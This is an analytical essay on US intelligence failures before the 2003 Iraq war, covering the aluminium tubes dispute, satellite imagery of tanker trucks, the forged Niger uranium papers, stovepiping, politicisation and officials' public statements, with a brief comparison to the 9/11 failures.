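The CIA judged that the tubes were most likely for centrifuges. In September 2002 it called them "compelling evidence" that Iraq had restarted its programme to enrich uranium with centrifuges. The DIA, the NSA and the agency that analyses satellite images, now the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), agreed. Energy, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, answered that the tubes could be made into rotors but were poorly suited to it and were probably for the Nasser 81. INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, accepted Energy's technical view and added that the Iraqis had made unusually little effort to keep the purchases secret.

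The CIA's analysts were not rocket specialists, so they relied heavily on the National Ground Intelligence Center (NGIC), the Army's experts on conventional weapons. NGIC thought it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets, because their walls were too thick and their manufacturing tolerances (the permitted deviations from exact measurements) were too tight. This made the CIA more confident in its view.

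NGIC's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81. The Energy Department had published them in August 2001, but the analysts said they had never received that report or had access to the IAEA's information. They also did not know the tolerances for the Medusa or for comparable American rockets, one of which has a 7075-T6 case and broadly similar specifications. They had spent their careers almost entirely on Soviet weapons. The Senate committee called NGIC's work a "serious lapse", and the WMD Commission agreed, since the analysts could have found most of these facts if they had looked for them.

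The CIA's analysts knew what inspectors had reported about Iraq's rockets in 1996, but gave it little weight because they doubted that the tubes the inspectors had seen were made of 7075-T6, a strong aluminium alloy. The Department of Energy thought this made no sense, since sanctions prohibited Iraq from having that alloy and Iraq had no reason to claim falsely that it did. The IAEA tested the tubes in early February 2003 and confirmed that they were 7075-T6.

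In September 2002 a CIA officer proposed getting the exact specifications of the Medusa rocket to see whether the new tubes matched. The agency refused, reasoning that the information was unnecessary because the tubes were for centrifuges. It did not distribute the specifications until November 2003. They were slightly looser than Iraq's and slightly tighter than those of similar American rockets.

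The CIA had a better case on whether the tubes would work in a centrifuge. Its analysts compared them with two early designs, developed by Jesse Beams and Gernot Zippe. Before 1991, Iraq had built a Beams-type machine with aluminium walls more than three millimetres thick. Energy objected that Beams had never got his design past the pilot stage and that the best version of Zippe's had thinner walls, although it later conceded that Zippe had made at least one rotor with thicker walls. Energy expected Iraq to return to the more advanced European design it had been copying before the 1991 war. The CIA replied that Iraq could not make the rotors for that design itself and would build what it could. This was a reasonable argument, but it did not explain why the tubes exactly matched a rocket already in Iraq's arsenal.

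The tight tolerances also favoured centrifuges less clearly than the CIA thought. They were looser than those Iraq had used for its earlier centrifuges, and workers would have had to cut the tubes down for that use, which would have wasted the precision. The Department of Energy told the Senate committee that inexperienced engineers often over-specify when they copy other people's equipment. The Iraq Survey Group heard a similar account in Baghdad. The rockets had been scattering, the head of military industry wanted quick results, and engineers who were afraid of him tightened the specifications without finding the cause. But the group also found that just before the war Iraq was accepting cruder, home-made tubes for the same rockets, so the rocket explanation did not fully account for the tight tolerances either.

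The estimate cited the price Iraq had paid, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of the purchase's importance. But an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy $19.27 for a tube without the tight tolerances Iraq had specified.

### What the tests could settle

The Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory examined the tubes' diameter for the CIA and found that a centrifuge of that width could enrich uranium, but not well. According to National Review, in a separate exercise the CIA assembled a "red team" of people from Oak Ridge who had built centrifuges. They judged the tubes better suited to nuclear use than to anything else. Their experience gives their view of the centrifuge question some weight, but they would have needed to know about rockets to rule out other uses, and the Army's specialists did not know enough about rockets either.

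To find out whether the tubes were strong enough, the CIA hired a contractor to spin them. The first test reportedly reached 60,000 revolutions a minute. The October estimate included this result but warned that it was only a rough indication and that more tests would follow. Nobody had balanced the tube beforehand, which is necessary for running at full speed.

In January 2003, further tests by the contractors at first seemed to show that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected that the test equipment might have failed rather than the tubes. The contractors then supplied corrected data, which the CIA took as proof that the tubes could withstand spinning at 90,000 revolutions a minute. The Energy Department, which had not taken part in the tests, did not think the data supported this. A former senior official said the tests were "like throwing a lighted match into gasoline". The department's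 written evaluation is dated May 2003, after the invasion, and the CIA was still reissuing its report on the results that June.

Better testing would not have ended the argument, because all the agencies agreed that Iraq could make centrifuges from the tubes, and no spin test could show whether it intended to. The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, a group of nuclear specialists from across the agencies, might have compared the two explanations. It offered to hold a meeting in the spring of 2002 and again that summer. According to the committee, the CIA answered in August that it was not ready to discuss its position. The CIA says it proposed that the committee write an assessment, which was not finished when Congress asked for the estimate. Either way, the specialists had not met by the time the agencies had to write the joint estimate in three weeks.

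### The dissent in the estimate

The Key Judgments of the National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) gave the majority's view of the tubes in a main bullet point. Energy's disagreement followed in a single bracketed sentence. INR had two paragraphs at the end, and a note in the opening paragraph directed readers to them. INR wrote there that Iraq's known activities did not "add up to a compelling case" for a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons, and that it was "far more likely" that the tubes were for artillery rockets. Energy and INR also set out their views at length near the back of the roughly 90-page document.

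A reader of the summary alone could learn that two departments disagreed about the tubes, but would find it harder to see how much their opinions should count. The estimate repeatedly used phrases such as "most agencies", which gave the NSA's view of a centrifuge rotor the same weight as the Energy Department's. One of Tenet's assistants told the WMD Commission that in such estimates the FBI's vote counted as much as Energy's.

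President Bush received a separate summary that named INR and Energy as the agencies behind the rocket explanation, so the tubes dispute was not kept from him. The summary also included INR's judgement that the evidence showed "at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort". In the Key Judgments, INR had written of "at least a limited effort" to maintain and acquire nuclear-related capabilities. The two phrases can be reconciled, since a country might maintain some useful skills and equipment without restarting a weapons programme, but the president's version was more sceptical. In the following months, the CIA continued to tell senior officials which agencies disagreed, but added that the rocket explanation was probably an Iraqi cover story.

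The public was told much less. The CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, an unclassified paper based on the estimate, appeared on 4 October 2002, three days after the estimate itself, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war. It said that "most intelligence specialists" thought the tubes were for centrifuges but "some" thought they were for conventional weapons, and did not disclose that those "some" included the Energy Department. It also left out a sentence from the secret version: "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs." The secret version said the agencies were seeing only a portion of Iraq's efforts, but the public paper said that Baghdad "hides large portions" of them.

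The Parliament of Australia later printed the Key Judgments with the missing words marked. It could do so only because the White House had declassified them on 18 July 2003, four months after the invasion began (National Security Archive, 2006). The rest of the estimate remained almost entirely secret. When the CIA released a copy in June 2004, only 14 of its 93 pages had any text on them (National Security Archive, 2004).

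The Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group on nuclear weapons, had made the disagreement public earlier. ISIS (2003) recalled that senior officials first spoke about the tubes in September 2002 as if nobody disputed their purpose. After the group revealed that well-qualified analysts disputed it, the administration admitted the disagreement but tried to discredit those analysts. Agencies in the majority even used this publicity as evidence for their view. NGIC and the CIA suggested that Iraq had read about the American dispute in the press and was exploiting it to support a false story about rockets. The WMD Commission complained that by this stage nothing could have disproved the centrifuge theory, since analysts counted evidence for rockets as further proof of deception.

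Another dissent concerned small unmanned aircraft. Most agencies thought Iraq was probably developing them to spread biological agents. The head of Air Force intelligence thought they were mainly for reconnaissance, because they were so small, and he was right. The majority also suspected that Iraq might use them against the United States, because an Iraqi purchasing agent had ordered American mapping software. A CIA analyst found that, as the agent had claimed, the software was offered on the same web page as the autopilots he wanted, so he might have ordered it by mistake. Several CIA analysts asked to soften the estimate's words "strongly suggests", but their request reached Tenet only after the board approving the estimate had met. He left the wording unchanged because the review was over and nobody had confirmed the new information.

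### Why Energy still agreed about the programme

The Department of Energy rejected the main evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme but accepted the conclusion. It relied instead on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, its efforts to bring its nuclear scientists back together, activity at suspect sites, and later discredited reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa.

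| Agency | What were the tubes for? | Was Iraq rebuilding its programme? | Was the other evidence enough without the tubes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA and DIA | Centrifuges | Yes | No |
| Energy | Rockets | Yes | Yes |
| INR | Rockets | Not shown | No |

The CIA and DIA told the WMD Commission that, without the tubes, they would not have concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Anyone who accepted Energy's view of the tubes and the CIA's view of the other evidence would therefore have had to side with INR. But the estimate counted Energy among the "most agencies" that supported its main conclusion, which hid the contradiction between Energy's reasons and the CIA's.

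The other evidence was weak. Nobody could show that Iraq had obtained the equipment it was looking for, and the sources on the magnets thought they were probably for missiles. The estimate stated that many workers at the planned magnet plant came from Iraq's old centrifuge programme, but they had worked on a different method of enrichment. At the meeting on the estimate, the National Intelligence Council's official for nuclear questions asked Energy to explain its reasoning and still did not fully follow it. An Energy analyst who attended later denied any political pressure but told the Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding. If so, sharing more evidence with Energy would have made little difference, because the department already had the evidence and was reluctant to state the conclusion it supported.

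The Arms Control Association reported that INR's head, Carl Ford, had told senior officials before the invasion that Iraq might not have restarted its programme at all.

### Tanker trucks at the depots

Until 2002 the agencies thought Iraq might have 10 to 100 tonnes of chemical agents left over from before 1991, and they had no evidence of large-scale production. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq was again making mustard gas and the nerve agents sarin, cyclosarin and VX. The National Intelligence Council acknowledged having "little specific information" about the stockpile, but estimated it at 100 to 500 tonnes, "much of it added in the last year".

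The change came mainly from satellite images of about 11 sites. From March 2002 analysts saw trucks carrying material to and from ammunition depots. Some were modified Mitsubishi water tankers, which the analysts called the Samarra type. In the 1980s such tankers had accompanied chemical weapons from Iraq's production complex at Samarra to places including Kirkuk airfield, from which aircraft attacked the Kurds. UN inspectors had confirmed in 1991 that the Iraqis used them for decontamination, which might well be needed when moving leaky chemical shells. Analysts also noticed freshly levelled soil that might have been hiding something, and security arrangements that they associated with the Special Republican Guard, the force believed to protect Iraq's secret weapons.

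From there they reasoned that a Samarra-type truck indicated chemical weapons, and that many such trucks indicated Iraq had already distributed chemical weapons to its forces. They inferred that to distribute so many, Iraq must have added to its stocks within the past year, and so must have restarted production. Every step after the first depended on what the truck was doing there. But a water tanker at an ammunition depot may be carrying water or standing by in case of fire, and it had never been clear that Iraq used all its Mitsubishi tankers for chemical work.

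NGA cautioned that images alone could neither prove nor disprove a link with chemical weapons. After the war, its analysts re-examined the Al Musayyib barracks, a site with some of the strongest signs of such a link, using inspection reports and interviews with former commanders. They concluded that the images had shown ordinary maintenance and supply work. The Iraq Survey Group found no chemical munitions at the barracks.

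### More photographs, more trucks

Even if the trucks had been carrying chemical weapons, the images might not have shown that Iraq was moving more weapons than before. Until 2000, American satellites over Iraq mainly supported the aircraft patrolling the no-fly zones. A study that year by a small office set up to improve intelligence collection recommended photographing suspected weapons sites more often. Coverage of those sites more than doubled between 2001 and 2002, and a major expansion began in March 2002, the same month analysts started to see new activity.

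In an invented example of the effect, a tanker is at Depot A one day in five throughout the year. Depot B has a tanker with the same routine, but no satellite has photographed the depot before.

| Depot and year | Days photographed | Days with a tanker in the picture | Share of pictures with a tanker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first year | 50 | 10 | 1 in 5 |
| A, second year | 100 | 20 | 1 in 5 |
| B, first year | 0 | 0 | Unknown |
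| B, second year | 50 | 10 | 1 in 5 |

An analyst who counts only sightings at Depot A sees them double from 10 to 20 and may conclude that the Iraqis have become busier. Dividing the sightings by the number of pictures corrects the mistake, since the share is one in five in both years. At Depot B, sightings go from none to ten, which looks like a new operation. No calculation can correct that, because no pictures were taken of Depot B in the first year, and the analyst can't know what happened there.

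Satellites did not regularly photograph Al Musayyib, for example, before March 2002, because nobody had linked it to chemical or biological weapons. Yet analysts confidently reported that activity there had expanded. According to the WMD Commission, the analysts did not know how much satellite coverage had increased or which targets had been added. The collectors had this information but did not explain it properly. The Commission said the apparent rise in activity may have been due at least partly to the extra photographs.

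A record of when each site had been photographed would have been easy to supply, and it would have undermined the claim that Iraq had added to its stocks in the past year. But it would not have shown what was in the trucks, so an analyst convinced that a tanker meant chemical weapons would still have seen evidence of them at 11 sites.

### What analysts lacked and what they dismissed

The satellite schedule is the clearest example in the chemical case of information that analysts needed and did not have. They also lacked information about some of their human sources. In July 2002 one source reported that Iraq had been making mustard gas in 1998. He also reported on its missiles and its nuclear and biological programmes. This should have raised suspicion, because Iraq kept such work in separate compartments and one man was unlikely to know about all of it. But each American specialist saw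 only the reports on their own subject, so they did not realise how much he claimed to know.

In other cases the analysts saw signs that a source was unreliable but used his reporting anyway. An Iraqi chemist claimed that Iraq had built a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. The analysts dismissed this as absurd but kept his claim that Iraq had learned to stabilise VX. Another source described a castor oil factory that could be used to make sarin. The analysts knew that castor beans yield ricin, a different poison, but decided he must have meant that the factory could make both. The WMD Commission accepted that a source without technical training may garble a true report. It thought the analysts had been too willing to reinterpret this one, given how little other evidence they had.

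Stovepiping was only part of the problem in the tubes case. NGIC's rocket analysts lacked Energy's report, which might have changed their advice and made the CIA less confident. The CIA's own nuclear analysts had the report of the 1996 inspection, Energy's objections and an offer to look up the Medusa, and they found a reason to set each aside. They told the Commission that, given Iraq's record of deception and its purchases, they could imagine only a very well-placed and reliable human source convincing them that it was not rebuilding its nuclear programme.

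## The Niger uranium reports and intelligence passed straight to policymakers

The Energy Department rejected the aluminium tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme, but it gave some weight to reports that Iraq was trying to buy uranium from Niger, in West Africa. The main reports came from forged papers. In his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, President Bush still told Congress that Saddam Hussein had "recently sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa". The CIA had had access to the papers since October 2002 but had not checked whether they were genuine.

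The Niger claim mostly went through official channels, where analysts had several chances to stop it. It is still often cited as stovepiping in the second sense, meaning that raw reports reach leaders without analysts checking them first. Officials bypassed analysts more clearly on Iraq's supposed partnership with al-Qaeda.

### Three reports from a foreign service

On 15 October 2001 the CIA's Directorate of Operations reported that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*. The information came from a foreign intelligence service, which supplied more for two further reports in early 2002. One of these included the purported "verbatim text" of a July 2000 agreement for 500 tons of yellowcake, a uranium ore concentrate that needs much more processing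 before it can be used in a bomb. The story fitted earlier reporting that Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican was arranging a visit to Niger in 1999.

The State Department's INR did not believe the reports of a uranium sale. In its assessment of 1 March 2002, quoted in Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?*, INR argued that France controlled Niger's uranium industry and would block such a sale.

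Vice President Dick Cheney had meanwhile asked the CIA for more information. The agency sent Joseph Wilson, a retired ambassador with contacts in Niger. A former prime minister told Wilson that he knew of no uranium contract with any rogue state, and that he would have known of one. But he also described meeting an Iraqi delegation in June 1999 to discuss "expanding commercial relations". He took this to mean uranium, and let the matter drop because of the UN sanctions on Iraq.

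According to *Niger Conclusions*, part of the Senate committee's July 2004 report, Wilson's trip changed no analyst's mind. Most analysts thought the 1999 meeting made the original reports more credible, while INR thought the trip confirmed that Niger would not sell. Both views could be right, since Iraq could have wanted uranium that Niger did not intend to sell. The committee said the CIA should have told Cheney about the trip and its findings. Wilson later quarrelled publicly with the committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium* reported that he admitted he might have "misspoken" about how much he knew of the forged papers.

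The October 2002 estimate stated that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure" uranium, which the committee judged an overstatement. INR's dissent on this point was accidentally placed in the section on aluminium tubes, partly because the agencies were rushing. The official in charge of the nuclear section kept the uranium reports out of the Key Judgments and told senators they were in the estimate only for completeness.

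### The papers from Rome

On 9 October 2002, days after the estimate appeared, an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a package of documents about the supposed sale. An INR analyst thought one of the stamps looked odd. A companion paper described a joint military campaign by Iraq and Iran, which were bitter enemies, against the world powers. The campaign was supposedly run from Niger's embassy in Rome. The analyst called this "completely implausible", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Yellowcake to 'Plamegate'*, and suspected the uranium papers too because they had come from the same source. INR told the other agencies that month that it seriously doubted the documents.

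The CIA missed two early chances to examine the Niger papers. Some of its officers received them but kept no copies and sent none to headquarters, because the embassy had already sent a set to the State Department. The agency's Counter Proliferation Division had the second chance in mid-October, but it neither checked the papers nor shared them with the weapons analysts at WINPAC, who did not ask for copies until months later.

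This was stovepiping in the first sense, and it happened inside one agency. The stovepiping does not entirely excuse the analysts, because INR's warning had reached them even though they did not have the papers. The Senate committee found that CIA and DIA analysts, even after obtaining copies, did not look closely enough to notice the obvious problems.

The International Atomic Energy Agency noticed errors in the documents as soon as the United States handed over copies. Its inspectors found forged signatures, misspelled words, wrong titles for officials and a reference to an outdated law. One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council on 7 March 2003 that the papers were forgeries. Kerr reported that the CIA agreed four days later. The invasion of Iraq began the following week.

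The CIA then discovered that the "verbatim text" in its February 2002 report contained errors from the forged documents. An analyst reading that text could not have checked the documents' stamps and signatures, but might have noticed a wrong weekday or an outdated law. The Senate committee, however, thought it reasonable for analysts to suspect until October 2002 that Iraq was seeking uranium.

In April 2003 the CIA withdrew two of the three original reports and reissued the third with a warning that it might contain fabrications. By June it no longer thought the other evidence was enough to conclude that Iraq had sought uranium abroad. The WMD Commission said in 2005 that it was still unclear who had forged the papers and why.

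### The sentence in the State of the Union

A draft of Bush's October 2002 speech in Cincinnati said that Iraq had been "caught" trying to buy up to 500 tons of uranium oxide. According to the Senate report, as reproduced by Leading to War, a senior CIA official gathered analysts to review the draft, and one of them raised concerns about the sourcing and some of the facts. Bush gave the speech without the line.

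The CIA did not apply those concerns consistently. In November it called the reporting fragmentary at best but said it showed that Iraq was probably looking for uranium abroad, according to a Justice Department trial exhibit. In mid-January 2003 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked what evidence of a nuclear programme there was besides the tubes. WINPAC cited the African uranium and did not mention the doubts about the documents. The National Security Council and the defence secretary's office also asked about the uranium deal, and the answers they received also left out the doubts.

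In the State of the Union address, Bush attributed the claim to the British government, which had published it in September 2002. Nobody in the intelligence agencies asked the White House to remove the sentence. Tenet had not read the speech, and the agencies had no formal procedure for checking speeches. A CIA official testified that he had told the White House to take out "Niger" and "500 tons", but the Senate committee found he was mistaken.

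Eight days later, Powell did not mention African uranium in his speech at the United Nations. He had spent days at the CIA reviewing his evidence, and officials there had told him about the doubts. The agency could warn a speaker about doubtful intelligence, but whether it did depended on who asked and which officials were present.

The DIA mishandled another uranium report. In November 2002 a Defense Department agency reported that a large quantity of uranium bound for Iraq was in a warehouse in Cotonou, Benin. An officer from the DIA's human intelligence service went there a month later and saw what appeared to be bales of cotton. The service did not report this until 10 February 2003, after both speeches. Even after the Niger papers proved false, the DIA told the defence secretary's office that other evidence supported the uranium claim. That evidence was Wilson's trip and the warehouse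 report.

### Hersh's account

In October 2003 the investigative reporter Seymour Hersh published "The Stovepipe" in The New Yorker. WBUR's *Artificial Intelligence* (2003) said he used the word for the "gaps, overrides and manipulations" that had cleared the way for war. His argument started from the checking procedures the government had built up over half a century, according to *Seymour Hersh on U.S. National Intelligence Estimates* (2003). Hersh wrote that senior officials had bypassed those procedures and taken raw reports directly. He also described a Pentagon unit, the Office of Special Plans, that searched for material to support the administration's case.

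Hersh relied partly on unnamed former officials, including a former senior CIA officer who told him a story about who had forged the Niger papers. Hans, in *Seymour Hersh's Pipedream*, called this story preposterous, although he thought much of Hersh's article valuable. Interviews with unnamed officials can reveal a practice that official files omit, but they cannot establish how often it happened or whether it changed a decision.

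The official record only partly supports Hersh on Niger. The CIA issued the original reports, the agencies put the claim in their joint estimate, and the CIA was still repeating it in January 2003. Analysts had the material but did not check it properly.

Hersh's account fits the INC better. Rockefeller noted in 2004 that the exile group claimed to have passed "raw intelligence" and defectors' stories directly to the Pentagon and the vice president's office. The WMD Commission found that sources connected with the INC had little effect on the agencies' assessments, but this doesn't contradict the group's claim, because information given directly to officials might not appear in the agencies' work.

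Exiles' stories could also reach official assessments through the press. The October estimate included the discredited INC defector's account of mobile laboratories but cited a *Vanity Fair* article rather than the DIA report on him, so a warning attached to that report might not have been enough to keep his story out.

### The Pentagon policy office

Douglas Feith's job as under secretary of defense for policy was to advise on policy, not to produce intelligence. Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* describes two groups under him. The Office of Special Plans had the task of examining raw intelligence on Iraq's weapons. The Policy Counterterrorism Evaluation Group studied links between terrorist organisations and the countries that hosted them.

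In September 2005, two senators asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. One of them, Pat Roberts, asked whether the Office of Special Plans had ever carried out "unauthorized, unlawful or inappropriate intelligence activities", according to the DoD Inspector General's *Text Version of DoD IG Report on the Office of Special Plans* (2007). The inspector general reported in February 2007 on Feith's policy office as a whole, which had produced "alternative intelligence assessments" of Iraq's relationship with al-Qaeda. Some of their conclusions contradicted the consensus of the intelligence agencies. This was neither illegal nor unauthorised, but the inspector general judged it inappropriate.

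Both sides could claim support from this. The Defense Department's account, DVIDS's *IG Report* (2007), emphasised the third finding, that the work had been legal and authorised. Feith told The New York Sun, in *Pre-War Intel Inappropriate but not Illegal*, that it was "bizarre" to call authorised work inappropriate. According to The Washington Times (2007), his successor, Eric Edelman, wrote that Donald Rumsfeld and his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, had ordered the work.

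Feith's objection is weaker than it sounds, because Rumsfeld's authorisation would not make the work reliable. A defence secretary may ask his staff to challenge the CIA, and after the tubes and Curveball it is hard to argue that nobody should have. But if a policy office circulates its own reading as intelligence, a busy official may not realise that the specialists have examined the same evidence and disagreed. The inspector general's finding concerns how the office behaved and does not establish how much its papers influenced the decision to go to war.

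Pentagon officials also met Iranians in Rome and Paris in 2001 and 2003, through Manucher Ghorbanifar, an exile whom *Prewar Iraq Intelligence* (Rockefeller, 2008) called a fabricator. They did not share the intelligence they collected there with the CIA. The Senate committee criticised Wolfowitz and the deputy national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, for withholding information about the meetings from the intelligence agencies and the State Department. This case combined both kinds of stovepiping, because the officials received unchecked information and the agencies that could have checked it never received it.

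### Whether pressure changed the judgements

The WMD Commission questioned the analysts who had worked on Iraq's weapons, and all of them said that political pressure had not changed their judgements. The former head of INR, whose bureau had dissented on the nuclear programme, said policymakers had never pressed for the "right" answer. The CIA's ombudsman for politicisation, who also interviewed analysts confidentially, found that those working on Iraq had been under more pressure than any others in the agency's history, but that the pressure was to produce papers quickly. The Senate committee's 2004 report found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their judgements about the weapons. Rockefeller, then the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the report did not fully explain the "environment of intense pressure" in which the analysts worked.

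The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) distinguishes direct from indirect politicisation. In the direct kind, officials bully analysts into giving them what they want. In the indirect kind, officials subtly signal which estimates they would like and how they might reward analysts who comply.

Interviews are good evidence against direct pressure, because an analyst would probably remember an order to change a paper, and some of the many people interviewed would have had reason to report it. They are much weaker evidence against indirect pressure. An analyst who sincerely believed that Iraq had chemical weapons could not easily tell how much of that belief came from the evidence and how much from working where everyone expected a war.

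Paul Pillar, the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2006 that the administration had put indirect pressure on analysts. He agreed that policymakers rarely ask analysts directly to reshape their findings, and that it almost never works when they do. War Is Crime's *Ex-CIA Official Faults Use of Data on Iraq* recounts his argument that the administration instead kept asking for more material that would help the case for war, especially on Iraq and al-Qaeda. Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006) highlighted his statement that the administration first asked him for an assessment of Iraq a year into the war.

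In an invented example, analysts have 20 reports suggesting contacts between Iraq and al-Qaeda and 80 that give reasons to doubt a partnership. Every week an official asks for any further information on the contacts. After three months he has a dozen accurate papers about the 20 reports and none about the other 80. Nobody has changed a judgement, but the official has a misleading picture, and the analysts have spent three months on one side of the question.

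The WMD Commission's chronology gives Pillar some support. In May 2002 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council for an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons, intended for publication. No classified estimate, which would have given the agencies' full joint judgement, was under way, and nobody requested one until the Senate did in September.

Pillar's earlier evidence gives his argument less support. The Commission interviewed the national intelligence officer for his region, the post he then held. The officer described a "zeitgeist" of official concern about Iraq's weapons and a growing belief among analysts that war was inevitable. But he said that this climate had not dictated the analysts' conclusions, and that he did not see how they could have reached different ones from the intelligence they had.

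Pillar had written that reports matching the administration's preferences got through internal review more easily, and the Christian Science Monitor's *Politicizing intelligence?* concluded from this that the pressure came from within the agencies. WINPAC analysts had similarly told the Commission that managers rewarded judgements that Iraq had active programmes and discouraged others. But managers may favour such reports because they know what their superiors want to read, so this does not refute Pillar. In an April 2004 survey, 17 per cent of WINPAC's analysts said that some managers with strong views made it hard to publish opposing ones, compared with 23 per cent across the CIA's analytical directorate. That suggests WINPAC was not unusual, although the survey came a year after the invasion.

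Comparing the assessments of Iraq's weapons with those of its ties to al-Qaeda is more informative than asking the analysts about their motives. Most agencies already shared the administration's suspicions about weapons, so it is hard to tell how much officials' demands, rather than the agencies' own beliefs, shaped those assessments. On al-Qaeda, analysts still found no partnership after repeated questions from officials, so demand from above was not enough to produce the desired judgement. The questions did take up the analysts' time, and when the CIA would not supply the conclusion, Feith's office wrote its own assessment.

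### What officials told the public

Neither the WMD Commission nor the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report examined whether officials had described the intelligence honestly. The committee took up that question in a second investigation, which party disputes delayed for years. Its report, *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated*, appeared on 5 June 2008, after a vote of 10 to 5.

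The staff compared five major speeches by Bush, Cheney and Powell, and other statements by senior officials, with hundreds of finished intelligence documents from before the war. They were testing whether each statement matched the intelligence of the time, so a false statement could pass if the agencies had made the same mistake.

| Public claim | What the committee found |
|---|---|
| Iraq had chemical and biological weapons | Generally supported by the intelligence |
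| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme | Supported, but without conveying the agencies' disagreements |
| Iraq was producing chemical weapons (said before the October 2002 estimate) | The agencies were less certain |
| Iraq had underground weapons facilities that ordinary bombing could not destroy | Not supported |
| Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners, or Iraq had trained al-Qaeda in weapons | Not supported |
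| Saddam Hussein was prepared to give such weapons to terrorists to attack the United States | Contradicted by the intelligence |

The committee also noted that the executive branch could declassify whatever supported its case and keep the rest secret. Rockefeller, by then the chairman, pointed out that anyone who disclosed the withheld details to correct the public account risked prosecution.

Four Republicans, led by Christopher Bond, called the report "a waste of committee time and resources", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*. They complained that the majority had refused to examine statements by the Clinton administration and by Democrats in Congress, and quoted several, including Rockefeller's. Rockefeller answered that members of Congress saw much less intelligence than the president and had received the October estimate only three days before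 the expected Senate vote on the war.

The Democrats' statements are a fair reply to the claim that only the administration believed in the weapons, but they do not affect whether Bush's and Cheney's words matched the intelligence. The minority's other complaint, that officials had no chance to respond, is more serious. The committee compared the speeches with finished intelligence, so an official who had relied on a raw report or a paper from Feith's office might have explained how an unsupported claim reached a speech, even though the explanation would not have justified the claim.

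The comparison also could not show whether anyone had lied. Rockefeller acknowledged that the committee had made no judgement about why a statement lacked support. In the same speech he accused officials of stopping "at nothing" to promote their message, a conclusion about motive that the report did not reach.

The committee did not compare the speeches with what UN inspectors were finding. Between November 2002 and February 2003, the inspectors carried out more than 760 inspections at about 500 sites. Crail writes that on 13 February their chief, Hans Blix, reported no evidence of active chemical or biological programmes or stockpiles. People familiar with the committee's report told Crail's publication that apparently neither the agencies nor the administration had moved to reassess the October estimate, which relied entirely on information from before the inspectors returned.

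## What combining evidence can and cannot do

The two commissions investigated nearly opposite mistakes. In 2001, officers at the CIA and FBI held true information about Mihdhar, Hazmi and Moussaoui, but nobody put it together. In 2002, analysts combined what the agencies had on Iraq's weapons, but much of it was weak and most readers could not tell where it came from. The WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) said that setting up centres to bring together all the relevant information was the obvious remedy after the 2001 attacks, but would not have solved the problem on Iraq, because "most analysts were thinking the same thing".

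### Nobody in charge of the case

The 9/11 Commission sorted the government's failures into four kinds: imagination, policy, capabilities and management. It used "imagination" mainly to mean a sense of the threat's scale. Before September 2001, al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans. The last National Intelligence Estimate on terrorism before the attacks, a six-page update from 1997, mentioned bin Laden in three sentences and did not mention al-Qaeda. Even Richard Clarke, writing to Rice a week before the attacks, asked her to imagine only hundreds of deaths.

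The failure of policy followed from this. Officials in both the Clinton and Bush administrations thought an invasion of Afghanistan practically inconceivable and never formally discussed one. For capabilities, the government still relied on Cold War institutions. Its air defences, for example, focused on aircraft coming from overseas.

The 9/11 Commission saw unshared information as a management problem and thought that people made too much of it. It wrote that phrases such as "information sharing" and "connecting the dots" "describe the symptoms, not the disease". The disease was that nobody was firmly in charge of a case and able to draw intelligence from anywhere in the government, assign tasks to each agency, follow progress and take obstacles to someone who could remove them. The agencies were like hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no attending physician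 to make them work as a team.

The search for Mihdhar in January 2000 bears this out. On 12 January the head of the CIA's Bin Laden unit told his superiors that surveillance in Kuala Lumpur was continuing, although Mihdhar had left for Bangkok four days earlier. On 14 January he told them that officers were still tracking the suspects, who had now dispersed to several countries. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that anyone was tracking them. When it asked who had been responsible for managing the case, James Pavitt, the CIA's head of operations, said everyone involved had been. The unit's chief said he had not thought it was his job to direct what should be done. Cofer Black, who ran the Counterterrorist Center, remembered the operation as one of many and described it as "interesting, but not heavy water yet".

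The State Department had issued Nawaf al Hazmi a US visa in Jeddah at almost the same time as Mihdhar's, and nobody was hiding the record. The NSA could have found Hazmi's surname in its database, and the State Department could then have matched it to the visa, but neither had a reason to look unless someone running the case asked. A rule requiring every agency to share its reports would not have produced the match, because there was not yet a report to share.

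The 9/11 Commission also listed ten missed opportunities to disrupt the plot. Judging by its descriptions, about half were failures to pass on information, such as the visa, the flight to Los Angeles and the identification of Khallad. The others, including the handling of Moussaoui's arrest, were failures to make a plan or to see what the information meant.

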